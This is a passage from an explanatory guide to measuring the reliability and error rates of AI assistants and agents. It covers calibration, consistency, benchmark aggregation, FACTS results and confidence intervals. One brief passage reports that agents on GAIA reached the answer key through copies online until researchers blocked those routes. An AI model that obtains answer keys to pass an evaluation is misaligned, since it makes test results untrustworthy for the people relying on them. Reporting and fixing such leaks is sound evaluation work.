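Calibration can also improve without an agent getting any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 40 points if it is right half the time. If a later version reports the same confidence but is right 80% of the time, the error falls to 10 points. Similarly, if an agent always reports 100% confidence, the Princeton version of its Brier score equals its accuracy. An evaluator comparing models of different accuracy should therefore also check discrimination.

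### The Princeton study

These measures come together in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, who borrowed its four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the twelve metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
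| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rules, and how serious the violations are in the others |

An agent's score for repeating the same kinds of action across runs can differ a lot from its score for repeating their order. For example, an agent might look up a hotel booking, check the refund date, cancel the booking and issue the refund in one run, then swap the first two steps in another. The two runs match perfectly on kinds of action but score only 0.5 on order. Most agents in the study chose similar actions across runs but varied their order.

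The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions, using only the Brier score for predictability. The score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times, and also did the five rewordings of it. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The results still varied, because small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change a model's output.

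They conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google makes it possible to compare two models released about a year apart:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
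| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Calibration (1 − error) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The newer model is much better calibrated, as the study found for recent models generally, so its stated confidence is closer to its actual success rate. But on GAIA, its confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with discrimination falling from 0.77 to 0.57, close to guessing. A user who wanted to double-check only the doubtful answers would have got more help from the older model. Across all the models, discrimination on GAIA didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally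 improved on τ-bench, though not for this pair.

Outcome consistency rose between these two models, but a score of 0.84 still means that between 17% and 25% of the GAIA questions had mixed results over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA, scoring 0.60, which means that between about 42% and 62% of the questions had mixed results. It scored 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. Testing the model only on τ-bench's customer-service tasks would therefore not have revealed how inconsistent it is on GAIA's open-ended research questions.

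The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is harder to assess. The two scores have different scales, so rises of 32 points in accuracy and 0.10 in reliability don't by themselves show that accuracy is improving faster. Robustness to faults and format changes was already close to its maximum for most models, so it had little room to rise. The overall score also isn't independent of accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics that way, because the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy. That should have helped the newer models, which makes their small gains on GAIA more worrying. The results for single metrics, such as the fall in discrimination, are more convincing than the overall trend.

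On safety, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones. In the τ-bench tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of its attempts.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their data, two of the agents averaged about 50% accuracy over the two benchmarks, but one had an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the other 0.67. They accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, since it would be consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty, but they say current models are far from perfect accuracy.

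The objection does get stronger as accuracy rises. At an average accuracy of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, as models A and B show. At 99%, it must lie between 95% and 99%, so accuracy alone predicts it well. The assistant's answers from documents, with an error rate of 3%, are fairly close to 99% accuracy, but its tool tasks are far from it.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can try different routes may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can drop or reweight any of their metrics that don't suit the application.

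For factual work, much of this conflict disappears if the evaluator compares the outputs' correctness instead of their wording. The assistant could caption the same photograph in five different ways, all of them right, and it has a consistency problem only if some of the captions are wrong.

The paper also lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and the cleaned τ-bench is so small that a single task counts for almost four percentage points of the score. The study used one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might give different results. A model, GPT-4o, judged the safety violations. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings.

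The GAIA results needed a further correction because agents could reach the answer key in several ways, including through copies of it online. The team discovered this while preparing the final version and blocked the routes they found.

### Do errors fall where people expect them?

People can manage a model that can't flag its own errors if they can predict where those errors will occur. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues questioned whether models become more reliable as they become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as evidence that a highly capable system can be unreliable.

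The newer models in the Princeton study only partly fit that title. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from those that take one or two steps to those that take six or more. As one would expect, every model was less accurate on the harder questions. Some models became more consistent on hard questions, probably because they failed them every time, and others became less consistent.

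There is only scattered evidence for later models. *DMAIC-Bench* divides its tasks into groups labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either in all three attempts or in none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the "stop" tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. A user who knew where one of these models tends to be inconsistent could infer little about the others.

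An evaluator can test people's expectations directly by asking a few typical users, before anyone sees the results, to read a sample of requests and say how likely the assistant is to get each one right. The discrimination formula applies to their predictions as it does to a model's. If they score close to 0.5 on tool tasks, for example, telling users to "check the difficult ones" won't protect them.

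## Combining error rates from different uses

The assistant's error rates are 6% for short factual questions, 3% for answers from documents, 15% for captions, 20% for tool tasks and 0% for medication questions. A manager deciding whether to release it may want to combine these into a single number, and there are several simple ways to do that.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted rate | Each rate times its use's share of requests, added up | 7.55% |
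| Pooled rate | 107 wrong outputs out of 1,360 test items | 7.9% |
| Plain average | The five rates added up and divided by five | 8.8% |
| Worst use | The rate for tool tasks | 20% |

Suppose the company has set an error limit of 8%. The assistant's traffic-weighted and pooled rates are within the limit, but its plain average is above it. All three rates come from the same outputs, so whether the assistant passes depends on the weights. Anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the results could pick ones that make it pass or fail.

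The traffic-weighted rate has the clearest meaning, since it estimates the chance that a randomly chosen request gets a wrong output. But it can change even if the assistant stays the same. If tool tasks grew from 10% to 20% of requests and short questions shrank from 40% to 30%, the rate would rise to 8.95%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests across all users, and few people's own requests match that mix. For example, someone who uses the assistant only for tool tasks gets a wrong result one time in five.

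The pooled rate weights each use by its number of test items, which the evaluator chose for other reasons. If the evaluator had tested 500 tool tasks instead of 100 and found the same 20% error rate, the pooled rate would have been 10.6%. The plain average depends on how the evaluator divides up the uses. Splitting tool tasks into calendar changes and bookings, each with a 20% error rate, would raise the plain average to 10.7%. The worst-use rate needs no weights, but it does not change when other uses improve, and a use with few test items can have the highest error rate by chance.

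### Weighting errors by their cost

These methods all treat a wrong dose as no worse than a wrong capital city. To allow for the difference, the evaluator can estimate what an error costs in each use and calculate the expected cost of a request:

expected cost = Σ share of requests × error rate × cost of an error

The costs below are invented, with a wrong short answer as the unit.

| Use | Share of requests | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected cost |
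|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 40% | 6% | 1 | 0.024 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 30% | 3% | 1 | 0.009 |
| Image captions | 15% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Tool tasks | 10% | 20% | 5 | 0.100 |
| Medication questions | 5% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.144 |

Tool tasks account for about 69% of the expected cost but only 26% of the expected errors, which affects what the developer should fix. Halving the error rate for short questions would lower the traffic-weighted rate by 1.2 points, and so would cutting the tool-task rate from 20% to 8%. But the improvement to tool tasks would reduce the expected cost by five times as much.

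The total is only as reliable as the severity weights, which are judgements, and it can be very sensitive to a rare but serious error. If the true error rate for medication questions were 4%, they would add 0.1 to the total, as much as tool tasks do. Sixty test items are too few to rule that out, as the next section explains. The total also counts 50 wrong short answers as equal to one wrong medication answer, and many people would reject any such ratio. They would do better to set a separate limit for medication errors.

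### Scores between random and expert

Some tests are easier to guess on than others. A common remedy is to put every score on a scale where random choices get 0 and an expert gets 1:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect expert scores 1, a model that gets 80% of yes/no questions right scores 0.60, because guessing would get 50%. A model that gets 80% of four-option questions right scores 0.73, because guessing would get only 25%. Gato's team used this kind of scale for its simulated control tasks. The relative error in MultiNet's robot tests is similar, but it uses a simple baseline in place of the expert.

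Normalising helps when the units differ, but it hides how often the model is wrong. The assistant got 15% of its 300 captions wrong. If people captioning the same images in a hurry got 20% wrong, and random captions were never right, the assistant would score 0.85/0.80, or 1.06, which counts as "better than expert". If more careful people wrote the human captions, the assistant's score would fall even though its own captions stayed the same.

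### Ranks and win rates

An evaluator who only wants to compare models can rank them on each task, without putting their error rates on a common scale. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Liang and colleagues published in 2023, made this approach prominent. It measured accuracy, robustness, fairness and other qualities across a broad range of tasks, and ranked models by *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against other models.

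A win rate ignores margins, so a model with an error rate of 5.1% loses to one with 5.0% just as it would to one with 0.1%. A model's position can also depend on which other models are compared. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example that starts with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then adds a fourth model, D.

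| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. With D included, B has 19 wins out of 27 and A has 16 (the paper gives 17 for A, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the order). The order of A, B and C is still the same on every task. B now leads only because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on six.

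This problem has no complete solution. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can satisfy three reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The conditions are then that no single task dictates the result, that a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall, and that the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

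The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, but they have a similar weakness. Suppose model A scores 90% on one yes/no test and 60% on another, while model B scores 80% and 75%. B has the higher average, 77.5% against 75%. If someone replaced half of the second test's answer key with coin flips, the expected scores on that test would move halfway towards 50%, to 55% for A and 62.5% for B. B would still score higher on that test, but A would now have the higher average, 72.5% against 71.25%.

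Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the rankings in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They also measured *diversity*, or how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree about which models are better. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None offered a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two extremes: copies of a single task, which are perfectly stable, and random rankings. Their code, *BenchBench* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2024), lets others measure both sensitivity and diversity in their own test suites.

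To measure sensitivity, they look for the largest disruption that irrelevant changes can cause, so ordinary changes should usually do less damage. But the problem also appears in ordinary cases. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on HELM's world history questions by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth and GPT-3.5 from fifth to fourth. They found reversals like this in 44 of 57 subjects.

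Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than this example suggests. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may have more structure. For example, the models might fit along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote then produces a consistent ranking, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. The models could be lined up this way for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested, or about 41%. An evaluator can check for this structure before relying on ranks. But Gordienko and colleagues combined different measures of the same task, so the figure may not apply to error rates from different uses.

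Anyone deciding whether to release the assistant can mostly ignore this debate. Its error rate for captions is 15% whatever other models exist.

### Fitting one ability to many benchmarks

Another approach assumes that every model has one underlying ability and every benchmark has a difficulty, then estimates both from the scores. This is item response theory, which exam boards also use. In its usual form, the expected score is

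1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above should score 73%.

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Two models' scores can be compared even if the models took different tests, provided that other models' results connect those tests. Epoch can therefore track progress over long periods, even after old benchmarks have become too easy. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

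Epoch AI's capability index lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1. The gap is nearly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly more capable on this scale. But a reader can't work out from a score of 155 how often the model invents a citation or describes an action that isn't in a photograph. A model that is unusually good at mathematics and unusually bad with documents can have the same score as one with the opposite profile.

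*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer-science research and development, uses a newer version of Epoch's model that keeps a little more detail. It fits the model to how far each run beats or falls short of a human reference solution, and to which parts of the task the run beats the reference on. Ten points correspond to one unit in the formula above, so an agent 10 points above a task's difficulty should pass it about 73% of the time, ignoring variation between runs. The strongest agent can pass the median task about half the time. The human reference has no score of its own, because scores depend on beating it.

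Even a weighted average of test scores can hide a model's weaknesses on particular tests. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in early 2026 with 57 points, but led on only six of the index's ten parts. GLM-5 was seven points behind overall but scored 45% on one test of agents, compared with Gemini's 40%.

### The FACTS suite

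In December 2025, Google released a four-part set of tests that comes closer to the assistant's problem, because it measures the same models' factual accuracy in several uses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes each part in detail.

| Part | Questions | What the model does | When a response counts as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 860 public ones, plus a private set | Writes a long answer from a supplied document | The document supports every claim that needs support, and the response addresses the request |
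| Multimodal | 1,522 | Answers a question about an image | It covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the graders' list of facts or common knowledge |
| Parametric | 2,104 | Answers a short question from memory | It matches the reference answer |
| Search | 1,884 | Answers a harder question with a web search tool | It matches the reference answer |

Every model uses the same search engine, so the search results don't depend on a company's own search product. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, holds the private questions and runs the tests. The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies, each averaged over the public and private sets.

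The next table gives six of the 15 models in the original results, with each model's place among the 15 in brackets.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 (1) | 69.0 (4) | 46.1 (2) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 (2) | 74.2 (1) | 46.9 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 (3) | 69.6 (3) | 44.1 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) |
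| Grok 4 | 53.6 (4) | 54.7 (10) | 25.7 (14) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) |
| o3 | 52.0 (5) | 36.2 (14) | 39.9 (8) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 (12) | 58.3 (7) | 41.5 (5) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 68.8 overall but only 46.1% on image questions. It clearly leads Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but a company whose users ask only about documents and images, in equal numbers, would have done better with the older model, which averages 60.6% on those two parts, compared with 57.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking also depends on how the parts are combined. Using average rank instead of average accuracy moves GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro into second place.

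A response can fail to be accurate without saying anything false, so subtracting the FACTS Score from one does not give an error rate. On the parametric questions, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast had almost the same accuracy, about 16%. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and was wrong on about 16%, while Grok 4 Fast was wrong on about 70%. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers of all 15 models, although it ranked fourteenth by accuracy.

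Omissions cause a similar problem with image questions. Graders found a contradiction in 42.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses and judged another 11.2% inaccurate only because they left out essential facts. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate overall, but fewer of its responses (35.3%) contained a contradiction. Google DeepMind's announcement of the tests, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that Gemini 3 Pro cut the "error rate" on search questions by 55% compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure counts every response that wasn't accurate as an error. If only wrong answers are counted, the reduction is about 50%.

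The accuracies also don't estimate how often ordinary users will get a good answer, because the makers chose difficult questions. For the parametric part, they kept only questions that five open models had all answered incorrectly.

Some parts also have a practical maximum below 100%. Two models grade the grounding responses, and the score averages their verdicts. In a check against people's judgements of 320 responses, one grader accepted 83% of the well-supported ones and the other accepted 73%. If those rates carry over, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. The same figures imply that the graders accepted roughly half and a third, respectively, of the responses that people had rejected. On image questions, the grader wrongly found a contradiction in nearly 18% of the responses that had none. Low scores on that part may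 therefore reflect the grader's errors as well as the models', and the plain average combines parts with different practical maximums.

According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Kaggle's leaderboard by 26 March 2026 with an average of 67.71%, including 85.56% on search and 78.93% on parametric questions. Both of those scores are higher than Gemini 3 Pro's in December, but the overall average is about a point lower. These scores imply that the newer model averaged about 53% on grounding and image questions, compared with 57.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. It appears to have improved at short answers and got worse at working from documents or images, though the two sets of results may not be fully comparable. Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% would still have topped the list in March, so Kaggle may have removed or rescored that model.

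### Is hallucination one trait?

If models that make things up in one use also tend to do so in others, a single number loses little information, and a test of short questions could replace a test of captions, which is harder to run. As a rough check, the table shows the rank correlation between each pair of parts of FACTS, calculated from the accuracies of the 15 models. A value of 1 means that two parts rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

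| | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 0.54 | | |
| Parametric | 0.28 | 0.54 | |
| Search | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

With only 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. Only two of the six correlations do, both barely. The suite's diversity is about 0.56 on Zhang and Hardt's scale, where 0 means that all the tasks agree and four unrelated rankings would average 0.75.

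This evidence against a single trait is weaker than it seems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came near the top on grounding but thirteenth and last on search. The makers had used Gemini models to filter the search questions, which may have put these two models at a disadvantage. They excluded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and, from two of the four groups of questions, those that a Gemini model could answer with a search. Without the two Gemini 2.5 models, the correlation between grounding and search rises from 0.04 to 0.54. Correlations are also harder to find among leading models, which are fairly similar in ability, than across a mixture of weak and strong ones. This may be why other researchers, cited by Gordienko and colleagues, have found that performance on many benchmarks varies along nearly one dimension.

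Accuracy also depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. The published figures for the parametric and search parts can be used to separate the two. The correlation between these parts is 0.23 for accuracy and 0.32 for the share of wrong answers, but 0.79 for the share of questions that a model declined to answer. GPT-5 mini and several Claude models abstained often in both parts, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely did in either. So a model's tendency to abstain seems much more consistent across these two uses than its error rate. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from two parts of one suite, both made up of questions with short answers.

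Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could use fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons to predict when it would give a false answer to a general-knowledge question. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the same neurons could be used to predict false answers in other subjects. They gave five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions in each of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. For every answer, they recorded each neuron's activity multiplied by the strength of its effect on later layers. They then trained a simple classifier in each area to pick out the few neurons that best predicted wrong answers, and tested each classifier in all six areas.

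The classifiers' average AUROC, the measure of discrimination used earlier for stated confidence, was 0.783 in the area they had trained on and 0.563 in the others, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions. In some cases the signal reversed. One model's code classifier scored 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons linked to errors in code were linked to correct answers there.

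Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination isn't one mechanism with a universal signature. Their results do show that developers who detect errors by watching neurons should retest a detector that works on trivia for each new subject. The broader conclusion is less well supported, because the study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentence about finance or an overlooked bug. The areas therefore differ in the type of task as well as the subject, and a classifier could fail to transfer because it had learned something about the format of the answers. Switching the neurons off also made almost no difference to how often the models were wrong, so the neurons' activity may be a symptom of errors rather than a cause. The models were small, and none of the tasks involved images or tools.

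Even a perfect result wouldn't establish whether a low error rate in one use predicts a low rate in another, because a model could use different neurons for law and science and still be equally unreliable at both. Combining error rates depends on that prediction, and the FACTS results suggest it is too weak to justify skipping any of the tests.

### The case for a single score

A single score makes comparison much simpler. A company choosing between two models has to weigh captions against tool tasks somehow, and written weights are better than an impression. Fixing the score's formula in advance also prevents a developer from advertising whichever result looks best. An index such as Epoch's may be the only way to track progress over years, because few of the original tests stay useful for that long. *The FACTS Leaderboard* says that analysing its parts separately gives the most complete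 picture, but it still puts one number at the top to make comparison easier.

A single score lets good results in one use make up for bad results in another. This is reasonable when the same person benefits from both, but not when someone who gets the wrong refund gains nothing from another person's accurate trivia answer. A single score also rewards developers for improving whatever is easiest to improve. Weighting errors by the harm they cause reduces this problem, but nobody knows the harm precisely, and a small change in the weights can alter which model ranks first.

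A single score is therefore more useful for shortlisting models than for deciding whether to release one. A release decision needs a separate error-rate limit for each use, so that a good result in one use cannot offset a bad result in another.

### A format for the report

The main table should have one row per use and a limit that the company set before the test. For the assistant, with invented limits, it might look like this:

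| Use | Share of requests | Wrong | Error rate | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 40% | 30 of 500 | 6% | 10% | Met |
| Answers from supplied documents | 30% | 12 of 400 | 3% | 6% | Met |
| Image captions | 15% | 45 of 300 | 15% | 20% | Met |
| Tool tasks | 10% | 20 of 100 | 20% | 10% | Missed |
| Medication questions | 5% | 0 of 60 | 0% | 1% | Not yet shown |

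The assistant isn't ready for release with all five uses, even though its traffic-weighted error rate is below 8%. That overall rate doesn't show what the company should do next. The company could switch off tool tasks until they improve, or make the assistant ask for confirmation before it changes anything. It also needs to test the assistant on more medication questions.

If readers still want an overall figure, it can go below the table in a sentence that states its weights: "7.55% of requests would get a wrong output if 40% were short factual questions, 30% questions about documents, 15% captions, 10% tool tasks and 5% medication questions." Readers with a different mix of requests can then recalculate the figure from the rows. For example, if half of a hospital's requests are about medication, half of the weight in its overall figure rests on 60 answers.

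## How many test items each use needs

The assistant got 6% of its 500 short questions wrong, but a different random sample of 500 would probably have given a slightly different rate. The *margin of error* shows how far a measured rate could plausibly be from the true one because of the sample. For an error rate p, measured on n independent items, the usual formula for a 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

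For short questions, this gives a margin of about 2.1 points, or a range from 3.9% to 8.1%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula covers only chance in the choice of items and in the assistant's answers, so grading mistakes add further uncertainty.

The overall rate has a margin too. The evaluator squares each use's share of requests, w, before adding up the uncertainties:

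1.96 × √(Σ w² × p(1 − p) / n)

For the assistant this comes to about 1.4 points, so its true traffic-weighted error rate, estimated at 7.55%, could plausibly be between 6.2% and 8.9%. A company with a limit of 8% can't be confident that the assistant meets it. Tool tasks are only 10% of requests but contribute 32% of the variance (the sum under the square root), because their error rate is high and the evaluator tested only 100 of them.

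### When a test finds no errors

The usual formula gives the medication questions an error rate of 0%, with a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the margin is always zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, however small the test.

A better approach is to ask which true error rates could easily have produced no errors in 60 questions. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 4.9%. A rate that high would raise the expected loss per request from 0.144 to 0.266, and medication would account for nearly half of that total.

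The same calculation gives the number of items needed to support a stricter claim. If the model makes no errors on the test, that number is about 3 divided by the maximum error rate claimed.

| To show that the rate is below | Items needed if none is wrong | Items needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company's limit for medication is 1%, so it needs 299 questions without an error. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 questions without an error only about 22% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the row and column before the test starts, because adding questions after each error until the assistant passes would make a false pass more likely.

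For rates above zero, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for the usual formula. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Bayesian alternative first treats all error rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After w wrong answers and r right ones, the error rate follows a Beta(1 + w, 1 + r) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

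| Use | Wrong | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 30 of 500 | 3.9% to 8.1% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| Answers from supplied documents | 12 of 400 | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Image captions | 45 of 300 | 11.0% to 19.0% | 11.4% to 19.5% |
| Tool tasks | 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| Medication questions | 0 of 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% |

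The upper end of the medication interval is 6.0% instead of 4.9% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The other four uses stay on the same side of their limits as before, though the upper end for captions is 19.5%, just below the 20% limit.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for confidence intervals, which relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over models of all abilities, and the intervals miss more often when errors are rare. If the assistant's true medication error rate were 1%, a 60-question test would find no errors 55% of the time, and each time the formula's interval would miss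 the true rate.

The disagreement is fairly small. Miller recommends the formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough. For the assistant, the choice of method matters a great deal in the last row of the table but hardly at all in the first three.

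### Five hallucinations in HalluScan

Published results can rest on very few errors. *HalluScan* (Cherif, May 2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, gave four small open models 50 questions from each of three sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 5 of the 200 outputs were hallucinations, or 2.5% (Wilson interval 1.1% to 5.7%). *HalluScan* reports a rate 37 times as high, 93%, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Even if the 93% were exact, the ratio could plausibly be anything from about 16 to 87.

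The interval is also misleading because it treats the outputs as 200 independent tests of a single model. All five hallucinations came from SmolLM2-1.7B, which had an error rate of 10% (4% to 21%). The other three models made no errors in 50 questions each, but their true rates could be as high as 5.8%. The 2.5% average is a poor estimate of SmolLM2's error rate and of little use for estimating the others'.

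Another result looks much stronger, but Cherif warns that it also depends on only these five errors. One detector, which flags an answer when repeated runs disagree, had an AUROC of 0.932 on these questions, with an interval from 0.883 to 0.976. The interval comes from *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the results already collected. Redrawing 10,000 times from results with the same five hallucinations can't show how the detector would handle a different one. On SmolLM2's outputs alone, the detector scored only 0.778, so some of the higher score may come from distinguishing SmolLM2's answers from the other models' answers, which is easier than finding SmolLM2's mistakes.

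### Items that come in groups

Suppose the evaluator had tested image understanding with 60 images and five questions about each, instead of captions for 300 separate images. If the assistant misreads one image, it may get all five questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than a question about a new image. With m questions per image, the effective number of independent questions is:

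n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same image. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if, for each image, the assistant gets either every question right or every question wrong. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 questions carry as much information as 300/2.2, or about 136, independent ones. At an error rate of 15%, the margin of error grows from 4 percentage points to 6. Writing more questions about the same 60 images would help only a little, since they could never carry as much information as more than 200 independent questions.

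Miller measured this effect on real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error (the margin before multiplying by 1.96) was about three times as large when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

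He recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming a value for ρ. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. Only their Bayesian model, which gives each group its own success rate, had the right coverage at every size they tried, but it had an advantage because they generated the simulated data from the same model. With mismatched assumptions about the AI models' abilities, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's.

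Repeated runs of one question are also a group. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, while testing twice as many questions cuts it by half. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds. If the assistant's 20 failed tool tasks fail every time and the other 80 always succeed, repeating them doesn't make the estimate of its average error rate more precise.

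Whether repeating the same questions is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (accuracy on the questions in a test) from *generalized accuracy* (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions). Enough repeats can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but measuring generalized accuracy that precisely requires more questions. A company releasing an assistant needs to know its generalized accuracy because users will ask new questions.

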